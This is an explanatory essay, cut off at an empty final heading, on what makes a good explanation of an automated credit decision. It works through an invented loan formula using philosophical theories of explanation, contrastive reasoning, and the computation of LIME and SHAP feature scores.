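# What Counts as a Good Explanation of an Automated Decision in Law and Philosophy

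## Automated decisions and the questions people ask about them

An automated decision is a decision about a person, called the decision subject, that a computer system makes or largely determines from data about that person. Banks use automated decisions for loans, employers for job applications, and public authorities for benefits. People who are refused usually want to know why. Both European and US law entitle a loan applicant to some sort of reply, but people disagree about what it should contain. Part of the difficulty is the word "explanation". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observed in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers all think explanations of AI are important, but few of them have checked whether they mean the same thing.

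### From data to a decision

A scoring system takes in features, which are items of data about a person, such as income. A model, which is a rule for turning features into a result, combines them into a single number called the score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the decision depends on whether the score reaches it.

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A lender computes

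score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years of credit history

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and grants a loan at 40 or more. One applicant has an income of 36, debts of 6 and a credit history of 2 years. That makes 36 − 12 + 6 = 30, and the lender refuses. The table sets this applicant beside two averages, one for everybody who applied and one for the people who only just got a loan.

| | Income | Debt | Years of history | Score |
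|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 36 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| Average of those just approved | 50 | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The formula is about as easy to follow as a model gets. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, name four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow, and the formula does well on each. It is linear, so an extra thousand of income adds one point whether the applicant earns 20 thousand or 200 thousand. It is monotonic, so more debt always lowers the score. It is continuous, so a small change in a feature makes a small change in the score, although the decision itself jumps from refusal at 39 points to approval at 40. And it has only three features, few enough to keep in mind together. Anyone can work out any applicant's score by hand, and Selbst and Barocas consider being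 able to work through a model in this way the least that understanding it requires.

Machine learning often produces models without these properties. Engineers supply a large set of past cases, such as former borrowers with a record of who repaid, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those cases. The effect of a thousand euros of debt may then depend on income, credit history and fifty other features, and may be positive in some cases and negative in others. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe such models as having millions of interdependent values. The engineers can inspect every value and still be unable to say what the model will do with the next applicant.

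Selbst and Barocas call this condition inscrutability and distinguish it from secrecy. A lender who hides a simple formula can end the secrecy by publishing it, but publishing an inscrutable model helps very little, because the lender's own staff also struggle to understand it. The popular term "black box" covers both situations, which is one reason demands to "open" it often fail to address the problem.

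### Simple models, and explanations after the fact

A lender that wants to explain its decisions can use a model simple enough to read directly, or keep a complex model and compute an explanation afterwards. Most of the technical work on explanation has gone into the second approach. Some methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, while others change one feature at a time and record how the output changes. Explanation tools, such as the widely used SHAP, commonly produce a list of features with a number showing how much each one raised or lowered the score.

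In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop using simpler imitations to explain black box models. If an imitation matched the original everywhere, Rudin argues, it would be the original, and nobody would need the complicated version. The imitation must therefore go wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model's output for one person in ten. An imitation can also reach the same output as the model by a different calculation. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the American data. An imitation that uses race may predict that model's outputs rather well, but it will then give the explanation "high risk because this person is black" for a model that has no race variable.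 Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning accuracy about what the system did.

This is a strong argument against imitations, but a weaker one against a single statement about a single case. "With an income of 46, this applicant would have got the loan" is exactly true of the invented formula, and a lender could establish a similar statement for a model of any complexity by rerunning the model with the changed figure. Such a statement is faithful, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

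Lenders that don't use a readable model usually cite accuracy as the reason. Selbst and Barocas accept that simple learning methods sometimes miss useful relationships that complex ones find. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for orderly data with meaningful features, which is roughly what a credit file contains. Rudin reports that on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. And a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. This evidence is from 2018, and much of it comes from Rudin's own projects, so it can't settle how much accuracy a particular lender would lose today. But a lender that cites accuracy should at least have compared its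 model with a readable one.

Whether a model is readable also depends on who is reading it. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, count a linear model as transparent only if it has a reasonable number of features, and think it explains something only to a reader who knows, for example, what a coefficient is and what happens when two features move together. They cite a study of decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that people in the field regard as a standard example of clarity. Readers without technical training wrongly took the question at the top of the chart for the most important one.

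### What "why" can mean

The applicant with 30 points who asks why may want to know how the system works in general or why it gave this result. The formula and the threshold answer the first question, and that answer is the same for every applicant. An answer to the second has to include the applicant's own income, debt and history. The technical literature calls these global and local explanations. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) illustrates how they can differ with an example in which income carries half the weight over all cases but credit history decides the case at hand. People who hear the reason for one decision tend to treat it as a rule, but Selbst and Barocas warn that a complex model may handle the next, similar-looking applicant on quite another basis.

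The applicant may also be asking what makes it right to decide loans in this way. Why does a euro of debt count twice as much as a euro of income? Why should years of credit history count at all, and why is the line at 40? These are requests for a justification, an account of why a decision was right or permitted rather than how it came about. Someone could know the formula and still be unable to answer them, because it would look the same whether the lender fitted the weights to thousands of past loans or an executive picked them arbitrarily. Selbst and Barocas therefore want people who assess a model to also examine records of how its makers built it and what alternatives they rejected. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use such systems, includes the same material under process-based explanation, which covers the steps taken in design and use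 to keep a system fair and safe. An outcome-based explanation, by contrast, gives the reasoning behind one result.

Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, in which the decision-maker names the main factors and then shows that the decision was right and just. Sokol and Flach report a looser definition from the computer scientists Biran and McKeown, in which a justification gives grounds for believing a prediction correct and need not match how the system works. Under the looser definition, the lender could defend its refusal by pointing to the applicant's insecure job, which might be a good reason not to lend even though the formula never took it into account.

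Górski favors justification, arguing that people expect a judge to give facts, legal grounds and the reasoning that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired during deliberation. On this view, a bank's customer should get the same instead of weights and formulas. The argument has some merit, but an applicant who receives only a justification, however well argued, can't tell whether the system had the right figure for their debts.

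### What the formula leaves open

Suppose the lender discloses the formula, the threshold and all three figures. The applicant can check the arithmetic, catch a wrong entry and see that they are ten points short, so Górski's view that formulas and weights are of no use to a customer seems too strong for a rule this simple. But the applicant still doesn't have a reason for the refusal, because the same numbers support several.

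Compared with the average of all applicants, the applicant's obvious weakness is a credit history that is six years shorter. People who only just got a loan have equally short histories, so what stands out in comparison with them is the applicant's income, which is 14 lower. The applicant owes less than the average in either group, so it would be strange to name debt as the problem, but with no debt the score would have been 42 and the lender would have approved the loan. The formula doesn't determine which of these factors the lender ought to mention.

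Advising the applicant is no easier. Ten thousand more in income would be enough for approval, and so would five thousand less in debt or four more years of credit history. The formula converts all of these into points at a fixed rate, but they are not equally easy for the applicant to change. The applicant may be able to reduce the debt by selling a car, but can only wait for a longer credit history.

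In March 2026 SCHUFA, a German credit agency with data on about 68 million people, introduced a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA promises that people can work out their score themselves without statistical expertise. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. One person could not see which factors had changed their rating or how to improve it. Another, who had more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695. A third asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

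These are striking cases that advisers wrote up, and vzbv warns that they don't show how common such complaints are. Several also concern the drop from the old score to the new one, which a formula for the new score alone could not explain. But the person asking about the flat wants to know why moving house should count against a borrower, and more detail about the points would not answer that. Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive if people can see what it is but can't find a sensible explanation for why it should hold, and they stress that simple models can be nonintuitive as well as complex ones.

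The readable score may also not be the one that matters. According to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA runs other models besides the public one, including a separate score for mortgages, and that some of these models are more complex. A home buyer could therefore recompute the public score exactly and still not know their mortgage score.

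### Who is asking

Which of these explanations is good depends a great deal on who wants it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by their role around a system and ask what each is trying to do. On their account, the decision subject may just be curious, but often wants to change the decision or to challenge it, and these aims call for different information. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know which changes within their power would bring the score to 40; the ability to change the outcome this way is usually called recourse. An applicant who wants the existing refusal reviewed or revoked, which is a matter of contestability, needs the figures the lender used and some ground for saying that the figures or the rule are wrong. Lenders worry that applicants who know too much will game the system. Sometimes they will, though Selbst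 and Barocas point out that a person who changes their behaviour to improve a score may also become a better risk. Paying off a debt is one example.

Officials and bank staff who deal with applicants need explanations too. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, the employee who meets the applicant only passes on the result, while more senior people have already decided what each score leads to. The employee needs to know that the inputs are right and to be able to answer the applicant's questions truthfully. An official with the power to depart from the score needs more, above all some idea of when the score is likely to be wrong.

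A judge who uses a score is in a similar position, with more at stake. COMPAS scores don't reflect how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The most useful thing for such a judge to learn may be what the system omits, and a list of the features that influenced the score won't show that. A judge who reviews someone else's decision, by contrast, needs the grounds for the refusal in a form that can be checked against the law.

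Finally, an auditor wants to know how the system treats people across thousands of cases rather than in one, what data its makers trained it on, and whether some group does worse for no good reason. In the invented formula, an auditor would probably look first at the three points for each year of credit history, because young people can't have a long history, whatever their habits with money. According to vzbv, a 22-year-old made much the same complaint about the SCHUFA score to an advice centre in Saxony, but an auditor would need figures on many applicants of different ages to find out whether the points reflect a real difference in repayment.

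## Philosophical theories of explanation and the role of contrast

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what makes a set of true statements an explanation. Their examples mostly come from physics and medicine, but their theories can also be applied to the applicant with 30 points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate really begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose most detailed and influential statement is Carl Hempel's.

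### Deducing the refusal

On the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means having to do with laws), people explain an event by deducing from general laws and particular facts that it happened. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions. The statement that the event happened must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs. They must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment. And they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim added that a full explanation could have served as a prediction, had anyone put the premises together in time.

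The lender can easily meet these conditions. The formula, the threshold of 40 and the applicant's figures together entail a refusal. A lending rule isn't a law of nature, but it covers every applicant and so can serve as one in the deduction. If the lender instead uses a learned model with millions of internal values, a printout of those values and the applicant's data still entails the refusal. Everything in the printout is true and testable, and it would have predicted the result. A program and its inputs determine the output, so every automated decision has a deductive explanation, even when nobody understands the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to accept a bare formula as an explanation, so it is very unlikely to accept the printout.

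The model is also too strict for the letters lenders actually send. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss the explanation that a car turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. They call it incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. "We refused because your credit history is short" would also be incomplete, since some people with short histories get loans. An unreadable printout therefore satisfies the model even though this more informative sentence does not.

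Famous counterexamples show that a deduction can fail to explain its conclusion even when everyone can follow it. The height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light together entail the length of the pole's shadow, and they explain it. The shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same laws also entail the pole's height, but nobody thinks the pole is that tall because of its shadow. The loan formula can be reversed in the same way. A score of 30, debts of 6 and a history of 2 years entail that the applicant earns 30 + 12 − 6 = 36, but the score is not the reason for the salary.

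Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. A man takes birth control pills, nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant, and so he doesn't become pregnant. Requiring every premise to be necessary to the argument doesn't exclude this case. As Lewis points out in *Causal Explanation*, someone can keep the pills in the argument by citing this weak law and leaving out the stronger one, that no man becomes pregnant. Similarly, a lender that refuses every applicant with fewer than 40 points could cite only the weaker rule that it refuses every left-handed applicant with fewer than 40 points. The refusal of a left-handed applicant with too few points then follows, and the argument needs the premise about handedness. If the rule said "female" instead of "left-handed", the deduction would still be sound, but it would suggest discrimination where there was none.

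For automated decisions, a fairly simple repair is to require that the law in the deduction be the program the lender ran, and that the deduction go in the same direction as the program. This excludes explanations that cite handedness or deduce the salary from the score. Some computer scientists take a similar approach. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), which sets the philosophical debate beside the history of explainable AI, describes "abductive explanations", each of which is a minimal set of input facts sufficient for the result. For the refused loan, however, the minimal set contains all three inputs. Income and history alone aren't sufficient, because with no debt the score would be 42. Income and debt aren't sufficient because a long history could have led to approval, and debt and history aren't sufficient because a high income could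 have done the same. A lender that used this method would therefore have to cite the applicant's income, debts and credit history, which the applicant could have guessed.

### Statistics, causes and interventions

Salmon's own remedy was to replace deduction with statistical relevance. A factor is relevant to an outcome within a group if the outcome is more or less frequent among members with that factor than in the whole group. Birth control pills make no difference to the frequency of pregnancy among men, so they don't explain why a particular man isn't pregnant. To explain a case, one divides the group by every factor that makes a difference, merges the parts in which the outcome is equally probable, and identifies the part the case belongs to.

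Applied to the lender's customers, this procedure oddly gives a score below 40 as the whole explanation for a refusal. The probability of refusal is 100% for applicants with fewer than 40 points and zero for the others, and no further fact about income, debt or history changes either figure.

An outsider with only records of past decisions might do worse. Applicants from a poor district might get fewer loans because they earn less, even though the formula does not use addresses. District and refusal would then both depend on income, without either causing the other. Salmon came to think that statistics matter to explanation mainly as evidence of causes.

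Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning everything the event depended on, directly or through a chain of other events. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and people who each name a different one as "the cause" needn't disagree about what happened. The causal history of the refusal includes the applicant's modest salary and the meeting at which somebody set the cutoff at 40. If the lender fitted the weights to old loans, it also includes former borrowers' failures to repay.

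Hempel compared a statement that merely names a cause to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the sea floor, so nobody will ever find all of it, but every coin is worth having. Explanation then comes in degrees, and even "your score was too low" has some value. Lewis defends the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The answer is thin, but it rules out the theory that opium merchants secretly give the patient some other drug. The lender's sentence similarly rules out a lost file. Lewis also counts negative information, so an applicant who suspects that their surname counted against them learns something from hearing that the formula does not use names.

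This account is so generous that a lender could truthfully pick whichever part of the history embarrassed it least. Lewis does say that an explanation can be bad because its information is false, scanty, disorganised, already known to the recipient or about the wrong part of the history. But he regards these as the ordinary faults of informing anyone about anything complicated, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network, and which part is the wrong one depends on what the recipient wants to know.

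James Woodward's interventionist account is more selective. An intervention changes one factor so that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. Roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The account handles the flagpole example because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, whereas changing an object's shadow indoors by moving the lamp would not change the object's height. It also handles the salary example, because the applicant would earn no more if a clerk typed 45 over the score of 30.

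The loan formula meets this standard very well. It shows that debts of 10 would have meant 22 points, and that a threshold of 30 would have meant a loan. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Woodward to observe that people who want AI decisions explained need at most the causal relationships among the variables in a given model, and aren't asking for scientific laws.

The restriction to a given model matters because changing an applicant's real debts may also change other things about the applicant. Changing only the debt in the file, from 6 to 1, is a clean intervention that raises the score to 40. But if the applicant sells a car to repay five thousand euros and then loses a job that required driving, income falls as well. The lender can answer questions about the file with certainty, but questions about the applicant's life depend on facts the lender doesn't have. Even the questions about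 the file are far too many to answer in one letter.

### The question and the person asking

Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that speakers leave much of the question unsaid. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) divides the question into a topic, which is what happened; a contrast class, which consists of the topic and its alternatives; and a relation of relevance, which determines what kind of fact can count as an answer. The complete answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". People who ask such a question assume that P is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some true and relevant A exists.

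The applicant's contrast class may be larger than the lender assumes. It could include a smaller loan, a higher interest rate or an interview with a member of staff. The formula only outputs yes or no, so a derivation of the refusal can't explain why the lender didn't offer half the sum. That depends on the lender's business decisions, not its scoring model. Peter Lipton similarly writes in *Making a Difference* that a typical deductive explanation shows why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because the derivation assumes that the glass held.

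What counts as relevant also depends on context. Van Fraassen invented a story in which a shadow explains the height of a tower, because the owner chose that height so that the shadow would reach a certain spot. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that if the asker's context can supply any relation of relevance, any truth can explain any other. A lender could then answer "Because you applied on a Tuesday" whenever that was true. The objection seems right insofar as something outside the conversation has to limit the answers, such as what the program computed or what the law forbids.

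Peter Achinstein treated explaining as an act in which a speaker says something to make a matter understandable. In his view, how good an explanation is depends partly on what the audience already knows and wants. The printout of millions of values could be a decent explanation for the engineer who has to repair the model but useless to the applicant.

An explanation can depend on context and still be right or wrong. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, call a theory thoroughly pragmatic only if context plays a part in it that can't be removed by stating the context openly. Much of what the applicant leaves unsaid can be stated. "Why did you refuse me?" is vague, but if the applicant adds "when you approved my neighbour", the right answer depends on the rule and the figures in both applicants' files.

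### Why this rather than that

Lipton observes that a cause may explain an event to one person but not to another. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. According to Lipton, they have different comparisons in mind. The drought explains why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves explains why there is famine in India rather than in other countries. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is called a contrastive explanation, and the alternative is called the foil.

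Lewis had already proposed answering such questions by citing something in the actual causal history that would not have been part of the alternative's history. He went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends also played a part, but it would have done so in a trip to Oxford too. Lipton objects that the rule lets in too much. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have helped cause a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

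Lipton therefore looks for an actual difference. His Difference Condition, in the 1990 wording that Miller reproduces, says that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q. This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event" from what led up to not-Q. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, this explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease. If both had syphilis, Smith's infection doesn't explain the contrast. The absent event must correspond to the cause of P, since the absence of an invitation from Cambridge doesn't explain why Lewis chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton admits that this idea of correspondence still lacks a principled definition.

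The condition works best with two actual cases. "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" involves only one, and Lipton's discussion shows why that question is so hard to answer. The answer depends on what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. It is unclear, for example, what would have been different before a race if the winner had lost. If the lender had approved the loan, the applicant might have had a higher income, smaller debts or a longer credit history, so the question has several correct answers.

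Lipton imagines that God gives the owner of a car that belches black smoke a complete deductive explanation of the smoke. This doesn't help the owner, because many of the causes it lists are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those might leave the engine dead. The owner needs to know why the car smokes rather than running normally. A specific foil, in this case normal running, narrows the search by holding fixed whatever the two cases have in common, even features that the person asking doesn't know about.

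### The applicant and the neighbour

Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?"

| | Income | Debt | Years of history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 36 | 6 | 2 | 30 | Refusal |
| The neighbour | 36 | 10 | 8 | 40 | Approval |

Their incomes are the same and their debts differ in the applicant's favour, so only the credit history is left to explain the difference.

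Miller describes a test by the philosopher Germund Hesslow that makes this reasoning precise. A factor explains why something happened in one case and not in the comparison cases if it would also have happened in those cases with the factor present, and would not have happened in the original case without it. In Hesslow's example, a barn burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette passes the test because other barns would also have burned if someone had dropped one in them, and this barn would have survived without it. Oxygen fails because every barn contains it and most don't burn.

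With a history of two years, the neighbour would score 36 − 20 + 6 = 22 and be refused. With eight years, the applicant would score 36 − 12 + 24 = 48 and be approved. The short history therefore passes on both counts. The income of 36 fails, like the oxygen, because the neighbour has it too and got the loan. Debt also fails, because with the applicant's debts of 6 the neighbour would have scored 48, an even safer approval.

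Some comparisons require an explanation that cites more than one difference. A colleague with an income of 42, debts of 6 and four years of history scores 42. The applicant would score 36 if only their income matched the colleague's, and also 36 if only their history did. Neither change would have been enough, so a lender asked about the colleague has to mention both differences. Lipton lists cases with several differences among the theory's unsolved problems.

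Some contrastive questions have no answer. Suppose the lender also gives loans to a few applicants below 40 points, chosen by lot, to find out whether they repay. If someone with exactly the applicant's figures wins the draw, no difference between them explains why only one got the loan, and the lender can only put the difference in outcome down to luck. Lewis holds that chance events have causes, which we can report in answer to a plain "why?", but that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than another.

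Miller turns these ideas into a definition that programmers can use, based on structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations for how they depend on each other. The loan formula with its threshold is a small example. An answer must cite both a cause of what happened and the corresponding cause of the alternative. In the neighbour's case, the answer is the pair "two years in your file, eight in your neighbour's".

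Miller also separates two questions that are easily confused. "Why P rather than Q?" contrasts what happened with something that did not happen, such as this applicant getting the loan. "Why P but Q?" contrasts it with something that did happen in another case, such as the neighbour getting the loan. Miller calls the neighbour's approval a surrogate because it stands in for the approval that the applicant never got. Lipton uses the word "foil" for Q in both questions. Miller knew of no work in AI on the second kind of question, but people do ask it. In a study of doctors who used an AI diagnosis system in intensive care, some wanted to see earlier patients who had similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

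A lender would have trouble answering here unless the neighbour agreed, because it can't show one customer another customer's file. It could use an invented or average customer instead, but then the lender would be choosing the foil.

A more serious limit is that the answer cannot include the weights or the threshold, because the lender applied the same ones to both people. Someone who thinks that three points for each year of history is unfair to the young will get no help from a comparison with the neighbour, because it holds the three points fixed. A comparison over time can bring the rule into the answer. If the applicant asks why the lender refused this year after approving the same figures last year, the answer has to be a change in the rule.

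### How people choose among causes

Miller had earlier reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and regards the contrastive form of everyday explanations as perhaps the most important finding. Mattioli and colleagues summarise the other findings. People select causes in a biased way, usually mentioning one or two out of a great many and favouring unusual ones, which is why they mention the cigarette when explaining the barn fire and leave out the dry hay. They also explain as part of a social exchange, and causes influence them more than probabilities do. A letter saying that most people with short histories fail to reach 40 points would therefore probably disappoint the applicant, even if it were accurate.

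This is good evidence about what people say and accept, but a lender shouldn't treat it as a guide to what people need. An ordinary explanation would leave out the applicant's below-average debts, even though repaying most of them may be the quickest way to get a loan.

### Whether contrast adds anything

David-Hillel Ruben doubted that philosophers needed a special theory of contrast. Ruben argued that some explanations involve no contrast. For example, excellent training may explain why someone is a good philosopher, without any "rather than". A defender of contrast can answer that the training explains why the person is a good philosopher rather than not being one, but Ruben considered "P rather than not-P" just a long-winded way of saying P. Where there is a real contrast, Ruben thought ordinary facts could express it, either that one thing prevented another or that some necessary condition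 was present in one case and absent in the other.

Dennis Temple had proposed, more simply, that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that this asks for too much, because it calls for an explanation of P and another of not-Q. On Temple's reading, the lender would have to explain the applicant's and the neighbour's entire scores, when the applicant wanted only the difference explained. The paresis case supports Lipton. Few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed it without explaining why Smith did when most people with syphilis don't.

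Ruben could accept all that. He doesn't find Temple's formula illuminating either, and he describes the paresis case as one in which a necessary condition was present in Smith and absent in Jones, which is close to what Lipton says. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether contrastive facts are a separate kind of fact. A lender needn't settle that, because it can answer the question about the neighbour using ordinary facts. But it has to know which neighbour the applicant means before it can decide which facts to report.

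Ruben's remark about long-winded questions also applies to the loan. If the lender can only approve or refuse, "refuse rather than approve" means no more than "refuse". An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" lengthens the question without narrowing it. Lipton agrees that such general contrasts leave too much open, which is why the comparison with the neighbour is so useful.

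### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving such explanations to people like the applicant. These explanations do not always answer contrastive questions. "With an income of 46, you would have got the loan" is true, but it does not explain why the neighbour got the loan and the applicant did not, because the neighbour got it with an income of 36.

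The right answer about the neighbour cites a difference of six years, even though four more would have been enough, and omits that repaying debts would also have worked. The applicant now understands the unequal treatment but would need a counterfactual explanation to plan another application.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are most similar when the alternative is the applicant's own approval, but Miller distinguishes them even then. Programs have long accepted "why not?" questions. MYCIN, an early system that advised doctors on treating infections, let them ask why it hadn't done something else. Miller finds that most later methods for such questions produce a counterfactual without explicitly using the difference between what happened and the alternative. He concedes that the missing step, from "46 would have been enough" to "you earn 36, and with your other figures you needed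 46", may be trivial for whoever writes the algorithm, but he thinks it is crucial for helping people understand a decision.

A list of influential features is further from a contrastive answer. In Miller's example, a program correctly labels a picture as a crow. An explanation of that label might list the bird's beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. The list is a fair account of what makes the bird a crow, but a poor answer to why the program didn't choose "magpie", since magpies have beaks and feathers too. A useful answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

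Mittelstadt and colleagues think most explanation tools produce output that is more like a scientific model than an everyday explanation. They compare these simplified models to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well except at very large or very small scales. Someone who knows where such a model breaks down can use it as a "do it yourself kit" to answer contrastive questions. An applicant who receives the same model without that knowledge has to guess both the foil and the model's limits.

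## How feature-relevance scores are computed and what they mean

A list that gives each feature a number is called a feature-relevance explanation. The two well-known tools for producing such lists are SHAP and LIME. Their general-purpose versions don't need access to the model's internals. They run the model many times on altered data and calculate the numbers from the results, so a lender can use them on the simple loan formula or on a model with millions of internal values.

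### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a simple linear formula close to one applicant. LIME makes thousands of copies of the applicant's data, with random changes in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. Then it fits a linear formula to the outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the following total as small as possible:

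closeness of the copy to the applicant × (model's output − linear formula's output)², added up over all copies

The linear formula's errors on copies close to the original count for more than its errors on distant ones. The user limits how many features the formula may contain, and the coefficients of those features are the explanation.

If the lender runs LIME on its score and sets it to report plain slopes, LIME returns 1 for income, −2 for debt and 3 for credit history. These match the lender's own formula because that formula is linear. Running LIME on the decision may produce nothing useful. The applicant is ten points short, so if none of the copies gains ten points, the lender refuses them all and every coefficient is zero. More widely scattered copies would include some approvals and give different coefficients. Somebody has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the facts about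 the applicant don't determine that choice.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is strongly non-linear even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no small linear formula that is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP scores features using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is already there. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings.

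Measuring a feature's contribution requires removing it, but most models can't run with a missing value. SHAP replaces the missing value with one from a baseline, which is the person or group the applicant is compared with. If the model uses three features and the baseline is the average of all applicants, the model can produce eight possible scores, depending on which values come from the applicant and which from the average.

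| Figures from the applicant (the rest from the average) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | Approval |
| Income | 40 | Approval |
| Debt | 52 | Approval |
| History | 26 | Refusal |
| Income and debt | 48 | Approval |
| Income and history | 22 | Refusal |
| Debt and history | 34 | Refusal |
| All three | 30 | Refusal |

Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. Let |S| be the number of features in S, and n the number of features altogether. The Shapley value of feature i is

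φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, after the features in S have already switched. The first bracket is a weight. If the features switch one at a time, in every possible order, it is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features have six orders. Income comes first in two of them, after debt alone in one, after history alone in one, and last in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

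In the table, switching income changes the score from 44 to 40, from 52 to 48, from 26 to 22 and from 34 to 30. Each change is −4, so the weighted average is also −4. The same steps give +8 for debt and −18 for history. The three numbers add up to −14, which is the applicant's score of 30 minus the average of 44.

The order makes no difference here because the formula is linear. Switching a feature from its baseline value to the applicant's changes only that feature's term, so the score always changes by weight × (applicant's value − baseline value). This gives 1 × (36 − 40) for income, −2 × (6 − 10) for debt and 3 × (2 − 8) for history. The same result holds if the baseline is a whole group rather than one average person, as long as the features are independent of each other. Lundberg and Lee state this too, but their printed version starts from the formula's constant, which is 0 in the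 loan formula, so the numbers would not add up to 30. The starting point has to be the mean score, 44.

### Reading the three numbers

The SHAP values of −4, +8 and −18 account for the difference between the applicant's score of 30 and the average score of 44. They don't depend on the lender's cutoff. If the cutoff had been 25, the applicant would have got the loan, and the SHAP values would have been the same.

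The applicant's debts took 12 points off the score, but the list shows debt as +8 because average debts would have taken off 20. Someone who used the list as advice would not repay the debts, even though repaying five thousand euros would be enough for approval.

The numbers also don't describe causes outside the file. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most methods of this kind compute associations relative to a chosen reference. Treating the results as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which hold even less often. SHAP can show that entering a shorter history in the file lowers the score, but not whether a long history makes anyone a better borrower.

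The lender could run SHAP on the decision instead, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. In the last column of the table, switching the credit history always turns approval into refusal, while switching income or debt never changes the decision. Credit history therefore gets −1, and income and debt get 0. But a zero for debt doesn't mean the lender would have refused no matter how much the applicant owed.

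*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that this can happen even with exact Shapley values. The paper calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts sufficient for the output, as all three features do in the refused application. Relevant features can score 0, and irrelevant ones can score higher than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. A defender can reply that Shapley values were never meant to measure this kind of relevance, but an applicant who sees a zero will probably think the feature didn't matter.

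### What replaces a missing feature

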